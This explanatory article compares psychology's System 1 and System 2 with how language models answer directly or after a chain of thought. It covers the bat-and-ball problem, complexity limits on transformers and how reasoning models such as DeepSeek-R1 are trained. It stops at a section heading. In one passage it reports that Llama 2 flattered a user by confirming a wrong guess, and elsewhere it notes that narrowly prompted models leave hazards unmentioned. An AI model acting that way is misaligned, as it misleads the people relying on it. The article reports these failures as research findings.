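# System 1 and System 2 in language models: do the labels fit, and does longer reasoning move a model away from its priors?

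## What do System 1, System 2, autocompletion and reasoning model mean?

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into two kinds, popularly called System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and automatic, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. Psychologists drew the distinction to explain why intelligent people make the same mistakes on simple problems. Researchers have since borrowed the labels for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many use System 1 for a model that answers at once and System 2 for one that first writes out intermediate steps.

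### The bat and the ball

The best-known illustration is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The price of the bat is $1.00 higher than the price of the ball, and the problem is to find what the ball costs.

Most people think of 10 cents. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in a passage that Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes, put this down to the way $1.10 splits so easily into a dollar and ten cents, ten cents being a plausible price for the ball anyway. But it is wrong. Write x for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and the two together give

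x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to examine the first answer they think of. In one, people are told that 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes and have to say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and fills a lake on day 48, and people have to say when it filled half the lake. The tempting answer is day 24, but the right answer is day 47. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them university students. A third got nothing right and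 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, fewer than half got all three right.

Frederick's evidence that 10 cents comes to mind first, and that people aren't simply bad at algebra, is indirect but fairly persuasive. Wrong answers cluster at 10 cents. People who got the problem right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, and nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of other people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed how tempting the wrong answer was. People also do much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is identical and the numbers are more awkward, but 37 doesn't split readily into an obvious answer.

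### From Wason's cards to Kahneman's book

*Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016) traces dual-process theory to the British psychologist Peter Wason, who began publishing experiments on faulty reasoning in 1960. In his selection task, four cards on a table show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only an A paired with some other number can break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right. Most choose the A alone, or the A and the 3, the two symbols the rule mentions.

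Wason and his student Jonathan Evans also noticed that people who had picked the matching cards defended their choice using the logic of the task, as Evans and Stanovich recount in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). Nobody said they had chosen the 3 because a 3 had been mentioned. In 1975 Wason and Evans proposed that two different processes were involved, a quick one that chose the cards and a slower one that, in these cases, mostly supplied reasons afterwards.

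Other psychologists arrived at similar divisions, usually independently, and each gave the two halves new names. In 1999 Keith Stanovich compared a dozen or so of these theories and used the labels System 1 and System 2 to avoid favouring any one of them. He and Richard West used the labels again in a widely read paper the next year. Kahneman adopted them from that paper in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which is how most people outside psychology know them.

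Its first chapter, which Scientific American reprinted as *Of 2 Minds*, lists examples of both systems. Kahneman's examples of System 1 include reading a billboard, knowing that 2 + 2 = 4, hearing hostility in a voice, and completing the phrase "bread and . . .". Engineers train language models to do the last of these, completing phrases. His examples of System 2 include filling out a tax form and checking a complicated argument. His standard case of slow thinking is 17 × 24. Nothing comes to mind at first except perhaps a rough range. To get 408, a person has to recall a procedure, follow its steps in order, and hold the partial products in memory. Their pupils widen while they work.

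Kahneman (2012), in *Two Systems in the Mind*, called System 1 and System 2 "fictitious characters" with no brain regions of their own. He half apologised for the terms but kept them because people find it easier to remember what a character does than to follow a sentence about types of processing.

### Defining features and typical ones

Popular accounts tend to treat many contrasts as if they were one: fast against slow, unconscious against conscious, biased against correct, associative against rule-based. Critics of dual-process theory pointed out that these features don't reliably occur together. Evans and Stanovich replied to those critics in an influential 2013 paper. Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024) ranks it second by citations among that year's papers in Sage journals. Evans and Stanovich conceded a good deal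 to the critics. By then both had stopped using "System 1" and "System 2", because the terms suggest two specific mechanisms in the mind, when fast thinking includes many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to well-practised habits. They use "Type 1 and Type 2 processing" instead.

They also reduce the definition to a few features. A process is Type 1 if it is autonomous, meaning that it starts automatically when its trigger appears and needs no attention to keep going. *Why It Matters* (2013), a commentary on the paper, describes this as running to completion once the conditions are present. For example, literate adults can't help reading a word they look at in a familiar language. Type 2 processes use working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Stanovich adds what he calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition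 separate from what one believes. Checking the bat-and-ball answer takes both working memory and decoupling, because one has to suppose the ball costs 10 cents, work out the price of the bat, add the two, and see that the total is wrong.

Everything else on the list is a correlate, something that often accompanies one type and may be missing.

| Feature | Type 1 | Type 2 | Status for Evans and Stanovich |
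|---|---|---|---|
| Control | runs by itself once triggered | can be started, directed and stopped | autonomy defines Type 1 |
| Working memory | little or no demand | heavy demand | defines Type 2 |
| Supposition | none needed | held apart from belief | defines Type 2 |
| Speed | usually fast | usually slow | typical only |
| Awareness | usually unconscious | usually conscious | typical only |
| Accuracy | biased on trick problems | more often right on them | typical only |
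| Link with intelligence | weak | strong | typical only |

Both Type 1 and Type 2 processing can produce correct or incorrect answers, and this is the point people most often get wrong. A chess master sees a strong move at a glance, and an experienced physician may recognise a disease the same way. These Type 1 responses are usually correct because they come from long practice in a setting with reliable cues. Someone can also reason at length and still reach a biased conclusion. Evans lists it as a fallacy to infer from the speed of a response that Type 1 processing produced it.

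Much of the evidence for two types of thinking comes from experiments that interfere with working memory. In one well-studied task, people judge whether a conclusion, which may be believable or absurd, follows from its premises. When an invalid argument ended in the believable claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes, 71% of participants wrongly accepted it. Only 10% accepted an equally invalid argument that some millionaires are not rich. If experimenters hurry people or make them hold something else in memory, logical accuracy falls and belief influences their answers more. People fall back on belief, whereas a task that had merely become harder would produce more random guessing. This is what one would expect if belief had been the default all along and the interference had disabled whatever normally corrects it.

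Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, therefore describe the two types as working in sequence. Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing may then revise it. (In Steven Sloman's rival theory, the two run in parallel and compete.) Revision depends partly on how right the first answer feels. People who are confident in it spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

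Evans and Stanovich also distinguish types of thinking, which differ in kind, from modes, which vary by degree. Within Type 2 thinking, for example, a person can be careful or casual, and can stop early or persist. This distinction matters for machines because thinking for longer is not necessarily a different type of thinking. The scheme still has critics within psychology. For example, De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, objects to the assumption that each kind of thinking can produce responses that the other cannot.

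### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word; "cents" might be one token and an unusual surname three or four. Training uses enormous amounts of text to adjust the network's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the tokens that come next in that text. A model with only this training is called a base model or, informally, an "autocompletion model", after the phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word.

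One run of the network, from text in to probabilities out, is a forward pass. The calculation goes through a fixed number of layers, typically some dozens, and then stops. To write anything longer than a token, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the lengthened text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole answer y with T tokens, given a prompt x:

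p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor on the right comes from one forward pass, so T tokens cost T passes.

A model usually picks a token by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after sharpening them somewhat. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and each reply is one draw from a distribution of possible answers. In Roitman's example, a model judges whether an email is spam and answers yes in 70 of 100 runs, which suggests an underlying probability of about 0.7. A hundred runs give only a rough estimate, since getting within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence can take 385.

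When a model must answer the bat-and-ball problem with only a number, it has one forward pass to get from the question to the first token of the price. That pass has the same number of layers as it would for 2 + 2, and the model can't add more. If, to use invented figures, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to "10" and 0.25 to "5", its immediate answer will be 10 cents most of the time.

A real model may well do better than that, because the problem appears in a bestselling book and on many web pages, generally with the solution. A model trained on those pages can produce "5" from memory, so a correct answer to the famous version is little evidence of whether the model reasoned.

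### Writing the steps first

Suppose instead that the model writes its working before it answers. It might write "let the ball cost x; the bat costs x + 1.00; together that makes 2x + 1.00 = 1.10; so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05". Intermediate text of this kind is called a chain of thought. The network is unchanged and still predicts one token at a time, but it can use every token it has already written to predict the next. Predicting the answer straight after the question requires solving the whole problem at once, while predicting it after "2x = 0.10, so x =" requires only dividing by two.

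Writing out the working also takes more computation. A chain like this one has perhaps fifty tokens, so it takes fifty forward passes, while the direct answer took one or two. The computation a model uses to produce an answer is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the much larger amount used once in training. Because the depth of a single pass is fixed, a model uses more computation on a hard question than on an easy one mainly by writing more tokens.

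It helps to put the two ways of answering side by side. Write q for the question, a for an answer and c for a chain of thought. Answering directly, the model draws from p(a | q). Answering after a chain, it draws a chain first and then an answer that depends on it, so across many runs the probability of a is

Σ p(c | q) × p(a | q, c), summed over all possible chains c.

In probability theory these two quantities must be equal, because averaging over all the possible intermediate steps leaves the probability of an answer unchanged. In a language model they can differ, because the network produces its direct estimate in a single pass and nothing in its construction forces that estimate to match the result of working the problem through. For example, a model's immediate answer may be 10 cents. If nine in ten of its reasoning chains set up the equation and reach 5 cents, and the tenth splits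 $1.10 into a dollar and a dime, the model will answer 5 cents 90% of the time after reasoning.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mostly by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Many current models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, so researchers can compare the same network's answers with thinking on and off.

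As in the psychologists' picture, a model has a quick default answer, which slow written work sometimes overturns. But the two ways of answering differ most visibly in length, which corresponds most closely to speed, and Evans and Stanovich treat speed as only a correlate of the distinction between the two systems. Engineers also disagree about where to draw the line. Roitman classes language models in general as System 2 because they produce text one token after another, and reserves System 1 for networks that return a decision in one or a few passes. So one question is whether the psychological labels fit language models at all, in their behavior and their internal workings.

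The other question is whether longer reasoning takes a model further from what its training made likely. The same trained network produces both the immediate answer and every token in a chain of thought, with probabilities set by training. Yet the chain that ends at 5 cents reaches a different answer from the immediate one. The answer to this question depends on whether "likely" refers to the model's own immediate answer, to what the base model would have written, or to how often a claim occurs in the text the model learned from.

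## Who has applied the two labels to language models, and to describe what?

AI researchers adopted the terms System 1 and System 2 before ChatGPT appeared, and they still disagree about what the terms describe. The terms have at least three uses, which often appear in the same sentence. One is to say that a model makes the mistakes a hasty person makes. Another is to say whether a model produces its answer in one pass through the network or in many. A third is as a design recipe, in which engineers build a fast module, a slow module and something that chooses between them. None of these implies the others. A network could answer in a single pass and never give 10 cents, the hasty wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and an engineer can build a two-part program without caring whether either part resembles a person.

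### Before ChatGPT

In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, titled *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. On one slide, Bengio (2019) listed the features of the two systems, with "Current DL" under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2. DL is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning had done best at perception, which people manage without effort. Reasoning, planning and working out causes were still to come. Bengio also put "non-linguistic" under System 1 and "linguistic" under System 2. Language models had no obvious place in this scheme because they were current deep learning but produced language.

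Bengio wanted neural networks to learn System 2 tasks themselves, rather than have the rule-based programs of classical AI attached to them. He called soft attention "a key ingredient". Soft attention lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, and almost all language models rely on it. In Bengio's scheme, it selects a few items from a large unconscious state to form a small conscious one.

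Kahneman agreed about the state of the technology in *Daniel Kahneman*, a January 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He called deep learning "more like a system one product" because it matches patterns and anticipates what comes next. He said it couldn't reason, so "there is no system two there", and that it couldn't represent causes or meaning. Fridman relayed a more hopeful forecast from the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who expected pattern matching to start looking like System 2 without much change to the networks.

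Kahneman was talking about programs that played Go and translated text, and he seems to have said very little about chatbots later. Nič (2026), in *Kahneman a chatbot*, searched for his comments and found only a May 2023 interview, in which he said that ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question but varies much less than people do. That comment is about consistency and doesn't assign ChatGPT to either system. He died in March 2024, six months before OpenAI released o1, so he could not have classified reasoning models.

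Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), a group at IBM and several universities, proposed the design recipe in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*. They drew what they called "a very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and programs that use logic, search and explicit knowledge. But they pointed out that human System 1 includes common sense and some grasp of causes, which machine learning then lacked. They also asked whether a machine's System 2 needed to work on one thing at a time, as a person's does, or whether that was just a human limitation.

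A year later Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, turned the idea into an architecture called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". It works as follows:

1. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience, with a confidence level. Its running time doesn't depend on the size of the problem.
2. A controller makes a quick check. It accepts the proposal if time or memory is short, or if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake.
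3. Otherwise the controller makes a more careful comparison. It runs the slow solver only if the extra reward it expects from doing so is greater than the cost.

In the version they were building, the controller multiplied the fast answer's expected reward by the solver's confidence in it. With invented figures, an expected reward of 10 and a confidence of 0.6 give 6. If the slow solver's expected reward is 9 and the penalty for running it is 2, the controller runs it because the gain of 3 exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 4, it would keep the fast answer. The slow solver runs only when the controller calls it, and the design doesn't assume that slow answers are always better.

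The SOFAI architecture is closer than most later uses of the labels to the psychologists' account, in which a person has a default answer and may revise it. The architecture is still in use. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) reported that a SOFAI-based planner beat leading planning programs on several measures, and *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) applies the same architecture to motion planning.

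### Language models become System 1

Once language models could hold a conversation, many researchers classed them all as System 1. *ThinkSum* (2022) treated the model as an associative system with a "knee-jerk reaction" and added a separate controller to serve as System 2. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, brought the idea to a wide audience in his 2023 lecture *Intro to Large Language Models*, where he said that the language models of the day had only a System 1. His reason, as summarised in Seven Mental's *System 1 vs System 2*, was that every token takes roughly the same amount of computation however hard the problem is, so a model can't stop and think.

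LeCun made the same point about language models, which he judged far more harshly than neural networks in general. "The amount of computation that goes into producing this word is constant", as Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* quotes him. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compared language models with the brain's language areas and asked, "What about the pre-frontal cortex?" He added a formula. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

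P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.01, the formula gives 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000, so a long chain of thought would almost always fail. The formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error and that a model never recovers from a mistake. A model that writes "wait, that's wrong" and corrects itself breaks the second assumption. The later success of models that write thousands of tokens before answering shows that the formula doesn't describe them.

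*Decoding Stumpers* (2023) cites earlier papers that credited language models with System 2 because of the models' arithmetic and analytical reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used tests designed for people and concluded that models can engage in both System 1 and System 2 processes.

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, applied both labels to processes within a single model. They described the network's attention mechanism as automatic, "analogous to system 1 reasoning in humans", and blamed it for models' tendency to give weight to whatever is in the prompt, relevant or not. When a user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and guessed Johnny Depp, Llama 2 congratulated the user on being right. In System 2 Attention, the model first rewrites the prompt without the opinion or the irrelevant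 material, then answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the original. With this method, Llama 2 correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

On 200 trivia questions with a user's opinion added, the method's rewriting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model scored without the opinion. On maths problems with a distracting sentence on the same topic, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) warns that the method's name is misleading, because the attention mechanism does not change and the same network just runs twice with different instructions. Attention had become the example of System 1, although Bengio had hoped it would take deep learning to System 2.

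### After o1

Karpathy's complaint implied that a System 2 model would be able to spend longer on a harder question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, seemed able to do this, and people began to call it a System 2 model. By February 2025 there was enough work of this kind for a long survey. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as System 1, "relying on fast, heuristic-driven decision-making", and o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as System 2. In that phrase, "fast" describes the model's computation and "heuristic-driven" describes its behaviour, but the survey treats evidence for one as evidence for the other.

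Other papers apply the labels to tasks, prompts or an agent's actions rather than to models. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes translation as one of the "System 1 tasks". *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a prompt with a narrow instruction puts a model into a System 1-like mode, in which it fails to report hazards it would otherwise mention. In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) label the actions of a web-research agent, a program that uses a language model to search the web and read pages. They call writing a search query System 2 and choosing which page to open System 1.

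By 2026 people still disagreed about whether language models had reached System 2. In July Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, described the move from System 1 to System 2 as AI's next milestone (Lee, 2026, *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*). In October Roitman, who counts all token-by-token writing as System 2, called GPT-4, Claude and Llama "quintessential System 2 machines", with or without a thinking mode. He says a typical language model takes half a second to five seconds to respond, while the specialised networks he calls System 1 take 10 to 70 milliseconds.

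| Author | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | deep learning in 2019 | deep learning to come |
| Booch and colleagues | machine learning | logic, search and planning programs |
| Karpathy | all language models in 2023 | nothing yet |
| Weston and Sukhbaatar | a model's attention mechanism | the same model rewriting its prompt |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama, DeepSeek-V3 | o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 |
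| Zhong and colleagues | choosing a page to open | writing a search query |
| Roitman | networks that decide in one or a few passes | GPT-4, Claude, Llama |

GPT-4 and Llama have been given both labels because Karpathy counts the computation behind each token, which is fixed, while Roitman counts the computation behind a whole reply, which grows with its length. They don't disagree on the facts about these models. Roitman says explicitly that he means the labels only as "a conceptual analogy" for how much computing a model does, not as a claim that networks think as people do.

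### What would make each claim true or false

The behaviour claim can be tested experimentally. If it is true, a model that answers at once will make the same errors as hasty people on problems it hasn't memorised, such as answering 10 cents, rather than 7 or 20, to a problem like the bat-and-ball question. It will also make these errors less often when it writes out its steps. The claim is false if the model's wrong answers are scattered or cluster around different values from people's. Popular accounts tend not to compare the two sets of errors. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, says that language models "move fast by default" and links this to their mistakes.

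The computation claim is partly true by construction, because each new token takes one pass of fixed depth. But the extra passes may not explain why reasoning helps, since a chain of thought adds useful text as well as computation. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tried to separate the two in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*. They inserted meaningless filler, such as spaces or full stops, just before a model had to answer a multiple-choice question. With the best filler, the smallest model's accuracy rose by as much as 12 percentage points. Larger models gained much less, and beyond about a thousand filler tokens accuracy usually fell to chance.

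So computation with no reasoning in it can help a little. A network processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so the filler only adds computation within a single pass, whereas each token of a chain of thought begins a new pass that can use the result of the previous one. The labels therefore conflate the number of passes with the amount of computation.

A design recipe succeeds if the combination does better than either module alone, given the same time and help. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SOFAI with a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B served as the fast solver with its thinking mode off and as the slow one with it on. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. After each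 failed attempt, a checking program gave the fast model feedback on its errors, for up to 15 rounds.

With that feedback, Granite with thinking off solved more of the largest problems than DeepSeek-R1 8B did alone. This supports the recipe less than it seems to, because DeepSeek-R1 got no feedback and a solver that needs 15 attempts is not very fast. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two took less time. The experiment mostly shows the value of a reliable checker.

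Zhong and colleagues ran a cleaner test on their research agent, swapping one module at a time on a set of 103 questions. With a large model that reasoned before every action, the agent got 65 right. It still got 65 when a small model with reasoning wrote the search queries, but only 59 when the large model wrote them without reasoning. For choosing pages, the reverse was true, and the agent got 66 right using the large model without reasoning but 58 using the small model with reasoning. The differences are only six to eight questions, but a second agent showed the same pattern. The finished system ran up to 3.28 times as fast as the original with similar accuracy. The module they called System 1 was the larger model, and it was also more accurate at choosing pages.

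## How does a reasoning model turn next-word prediction into step-by-step reasoning?

A reasoning model predicts tokens exactly as a base model does, but training has made it likely to write tokens that help with its later predictions. Take 47 × 36. Written out, it goes

47 × 30 = 1,410
47 × 6 = 282
1,410 + 282 = 1,692

A model that answers 47 × 36 immediately has to write the leading digits of 1,692 first, and the 6 depends on both partial products, 282 and 1,410. The model therefore has to compute both products and add them in a single pass, before it has written anything. If it writes out the steps, no single prediction is harder than 47 × 6 or one short addition.

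### Why the result has to be written down

Almost all language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has its own column of numbers, which each layer updates using the previous layer's numbers for that token and earlier ones. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down. If a 60-layer model computes an intermediate result of 1,410 in layer 40, only the 20 layers above can use it. Once the model writes 1,410 as text, it enters the next pass at the first layer, so all 60 layers are available for the rest of the calculation.

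In this way, a chain of 50 tokens can take a calculation through as many as 3,000 successive layers. But each return from the top layer to the bottom carries only about 17 bits, the information conveyed by choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compare the written token to a "recurrent state", the running memory that older kinds of network carried from one word to the next and that transformers lack.

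### What one pass can compute, and what a chain adds

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. It describes fairly exactly which additional problems a model can solve with the extra depth.

One pass of a transformer falls within the complexity class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows, their size grows no faster than some power of the input length, and their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. *Let Me Think!* (2025) states the result for realistic networks: for any transformer of bounded depth, some function in TC⁰ matches its output to within a very small error. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place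 them in this class.

TC⁰ contains sorting, division and the multiplication of whole numbers of any length, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. So the theory doesn't rule out a transformer doing 47 × 36, or a much longer multiplication, in one pass. If a model needs to write out the steps, the reason is what it has learned, not its architecture.

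Problems seem to need more than one pass when each step depends on the result of the step before. For example, given a long list of swaps among five coloured cups in a row, the obvious way to work out where the red cup ends up is to follow the swaps in order, and nobody knows how to find the answer at constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal list harder cases, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call such problems "inherently serial" and count physical simulation and much mathematical reasoning among them.

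A long enough chain of thought gets around the limit. Guhao Feng and colleagues showed this in 2023 for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how the gain depends on the number of tokens the model may write.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none | problems within TC⁰ | multiplying, sorting |
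| about log n | still within TC⁰ | no known gain |
| about n | everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | following the cups |
| about n² | more, including some problems on networks | finding a route through one-way streets |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the class P | solving systems of linear equations |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. The proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with a tape that theorists use as a standard model. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step, which way it moved and what state it is in. To compute the next step, the transformer needs the symbol at the current tape position, which it retrieves from the token that recorded the last write there. Simulating t steps therefore takes about t tokens.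 Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps. Transformers with polynomially long chains can therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

In the row for log n, the extra steps are no better than none at this level of description, and *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) has a short proof of this. Suppose the vocabulary has two symbols and the input is 1,024 symbols long. A chain of log₂ 1,024 = 10 tokens can take only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms, so a shallow circuit can test every possible chain in parallel and pick out the one the model would have written. A chain as long as the input can take 2¹⁰²⁴ forms, which is too many for this method to work.

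Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) studied this question using circuits. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their finding that a chain of thought lets a constant-depth network solve serial problems that would otherwise require a number of layers proportional to the problem's size. With a polynomially long chain, two layers are enough to carry out any polynomial-size circuit.

These theorems concern what some setting of the network's internal numbers could do as inputs grow without limit, not whether training will find that setting. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that most of the theory covers what transformers can express and little of it covers what they can learn. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. The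 theorems imply nothing about a list of eight swaps, since a deep enough network can handle any fixed length. They do explain why writing out intermediate steps should help more as serial problems get longer.

### Do the assumptions survive 2026?

A polynomially long chain provably gives exactly P, but the claims about what one pass cannot do depend on conjectures. One pass gives less than P if TC⁰ and P are different, which nobody has proved. Showing that one pass cannot follow the cups requires the stronger assumption that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of circuits with two-input gates whose depth may grow with log n. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, constant depth is enough to follow the cups.

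Two results that AI systems produced in autumn 2026 might make a reader doubt the claims above. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a working assumption in the field about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. The other proved VP ≠ VNP, a well-known conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the refutation lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof raised it to 96%.

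Neither result affects the assumptions about transformers. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned problems thought to lie outside P, whereas TC⁰ and NC¹ are both well inside it. VP and VNP are classes of algebraic formulas, and Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that separating them doesn't separate the ordinary classes. One of OpenAI's October proofs showed that randomness adds nothing to computation with very little memory. That merges some classes above NC¹ but doesn't affect TC⁰. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's web page on the October release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. The paper *Seeing vs. Counting* (November 2026) lists the classes from TC⁰ upwards and describes every step as "conjectured strict and none proved".

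The assumptions are still widely believed but unproved, and a proof looks distant. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would require showing that some problem in NC¹ needs more gates than any power of the input length n, at every constant depth. For majority-type circuits only three layers deep, with weights of moderate size, the best known lower bound is about n^1.5, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026). Resolving P versus NP wouldn't help, and that question is also open. Fortnow wrote in December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that the field has no good approach to it.

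One version of the gap can be proved without relying on a conjecture. If the numbers inside the network have a fixed precision regardless of input length, a single pass is limited to a smaller class of problems, AC⁰, according to the theory review in *LED* (2026). Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. A model can solve this problem by writing "odd" or "even" after each digit, because each step requires only the previous answer and the next digit.

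### An average over chains

Because a model samples its chains, it may split 36 into 30 and 6 on one run and round it up to 40 on the next. Its chance of giving answer y to question x is therefore the average described earlier, here with z for the chain:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The probability that a reasoning model gives a particular answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning it could write first, with each chain weighted by the model's probability of writing it. Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible chains of 50 tokens. But each run of the model samples one chain and the answer that follows it.

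The formula shows that a model can improve by producing good chains more often or by answering more accurately from a given chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model sets out 47 × 36 properly in 60% of its chains and then answers correctly 98% of the time. In the other 40% it estimates loosely and is right 15% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.15, or about 65%. If training raises the share of proper chains to 95% and changes nothing else, accuracy becomes 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 94%. The whole gain comes from setting out the problem properly more often, since the model is no better at any single step of arithmetic.

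### From prompts to rewards

In 2021 researchers at Google trained models to write intermediate steps on what they called a scratchpad. A year later Jason Wei and colleagues, also at Google, found that a large model could do this without extra training. When they put eight worked examples in the prompt, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues soon got a similar effect from the instruction to think step by step, with no examples. The base model's training data included many worked solutions, and these prompts made similar text the likely continuation.

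Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2022) also raised PaLM's score on the same problems, to 74.4%, by sampling many chains for each problem and taking the most common final answer. This vote roughly estimates the sum above, using about 40 sampled chains instead of all 10²⁵⁰.

Chains of thought produced by prompting resembled published solutions, which leave out the false starts. A model that made a mistake in an early step usually continued as if that step were correct.

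Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to produce chains of thought that lead to correct answers. The model samples solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions that pass. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous, but OpenAI published few details. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own version in January 2025.

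DeepSeek started with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used a short template to tell it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model for using the markers and for giving the right answer, which a program could check by comparing it with a known solution or, for code, by running tests. During training, the model's average score for a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

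The model that came out of this, R1-Zero, was hard to read and switched between languages in mid-thought. For the released version, DeepSeek-R1, the company added several stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable chains of thought.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with a small extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled many solutions from the result, kept about 600,000 good ones, added some 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on all of them.
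4. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

### One update, step by step

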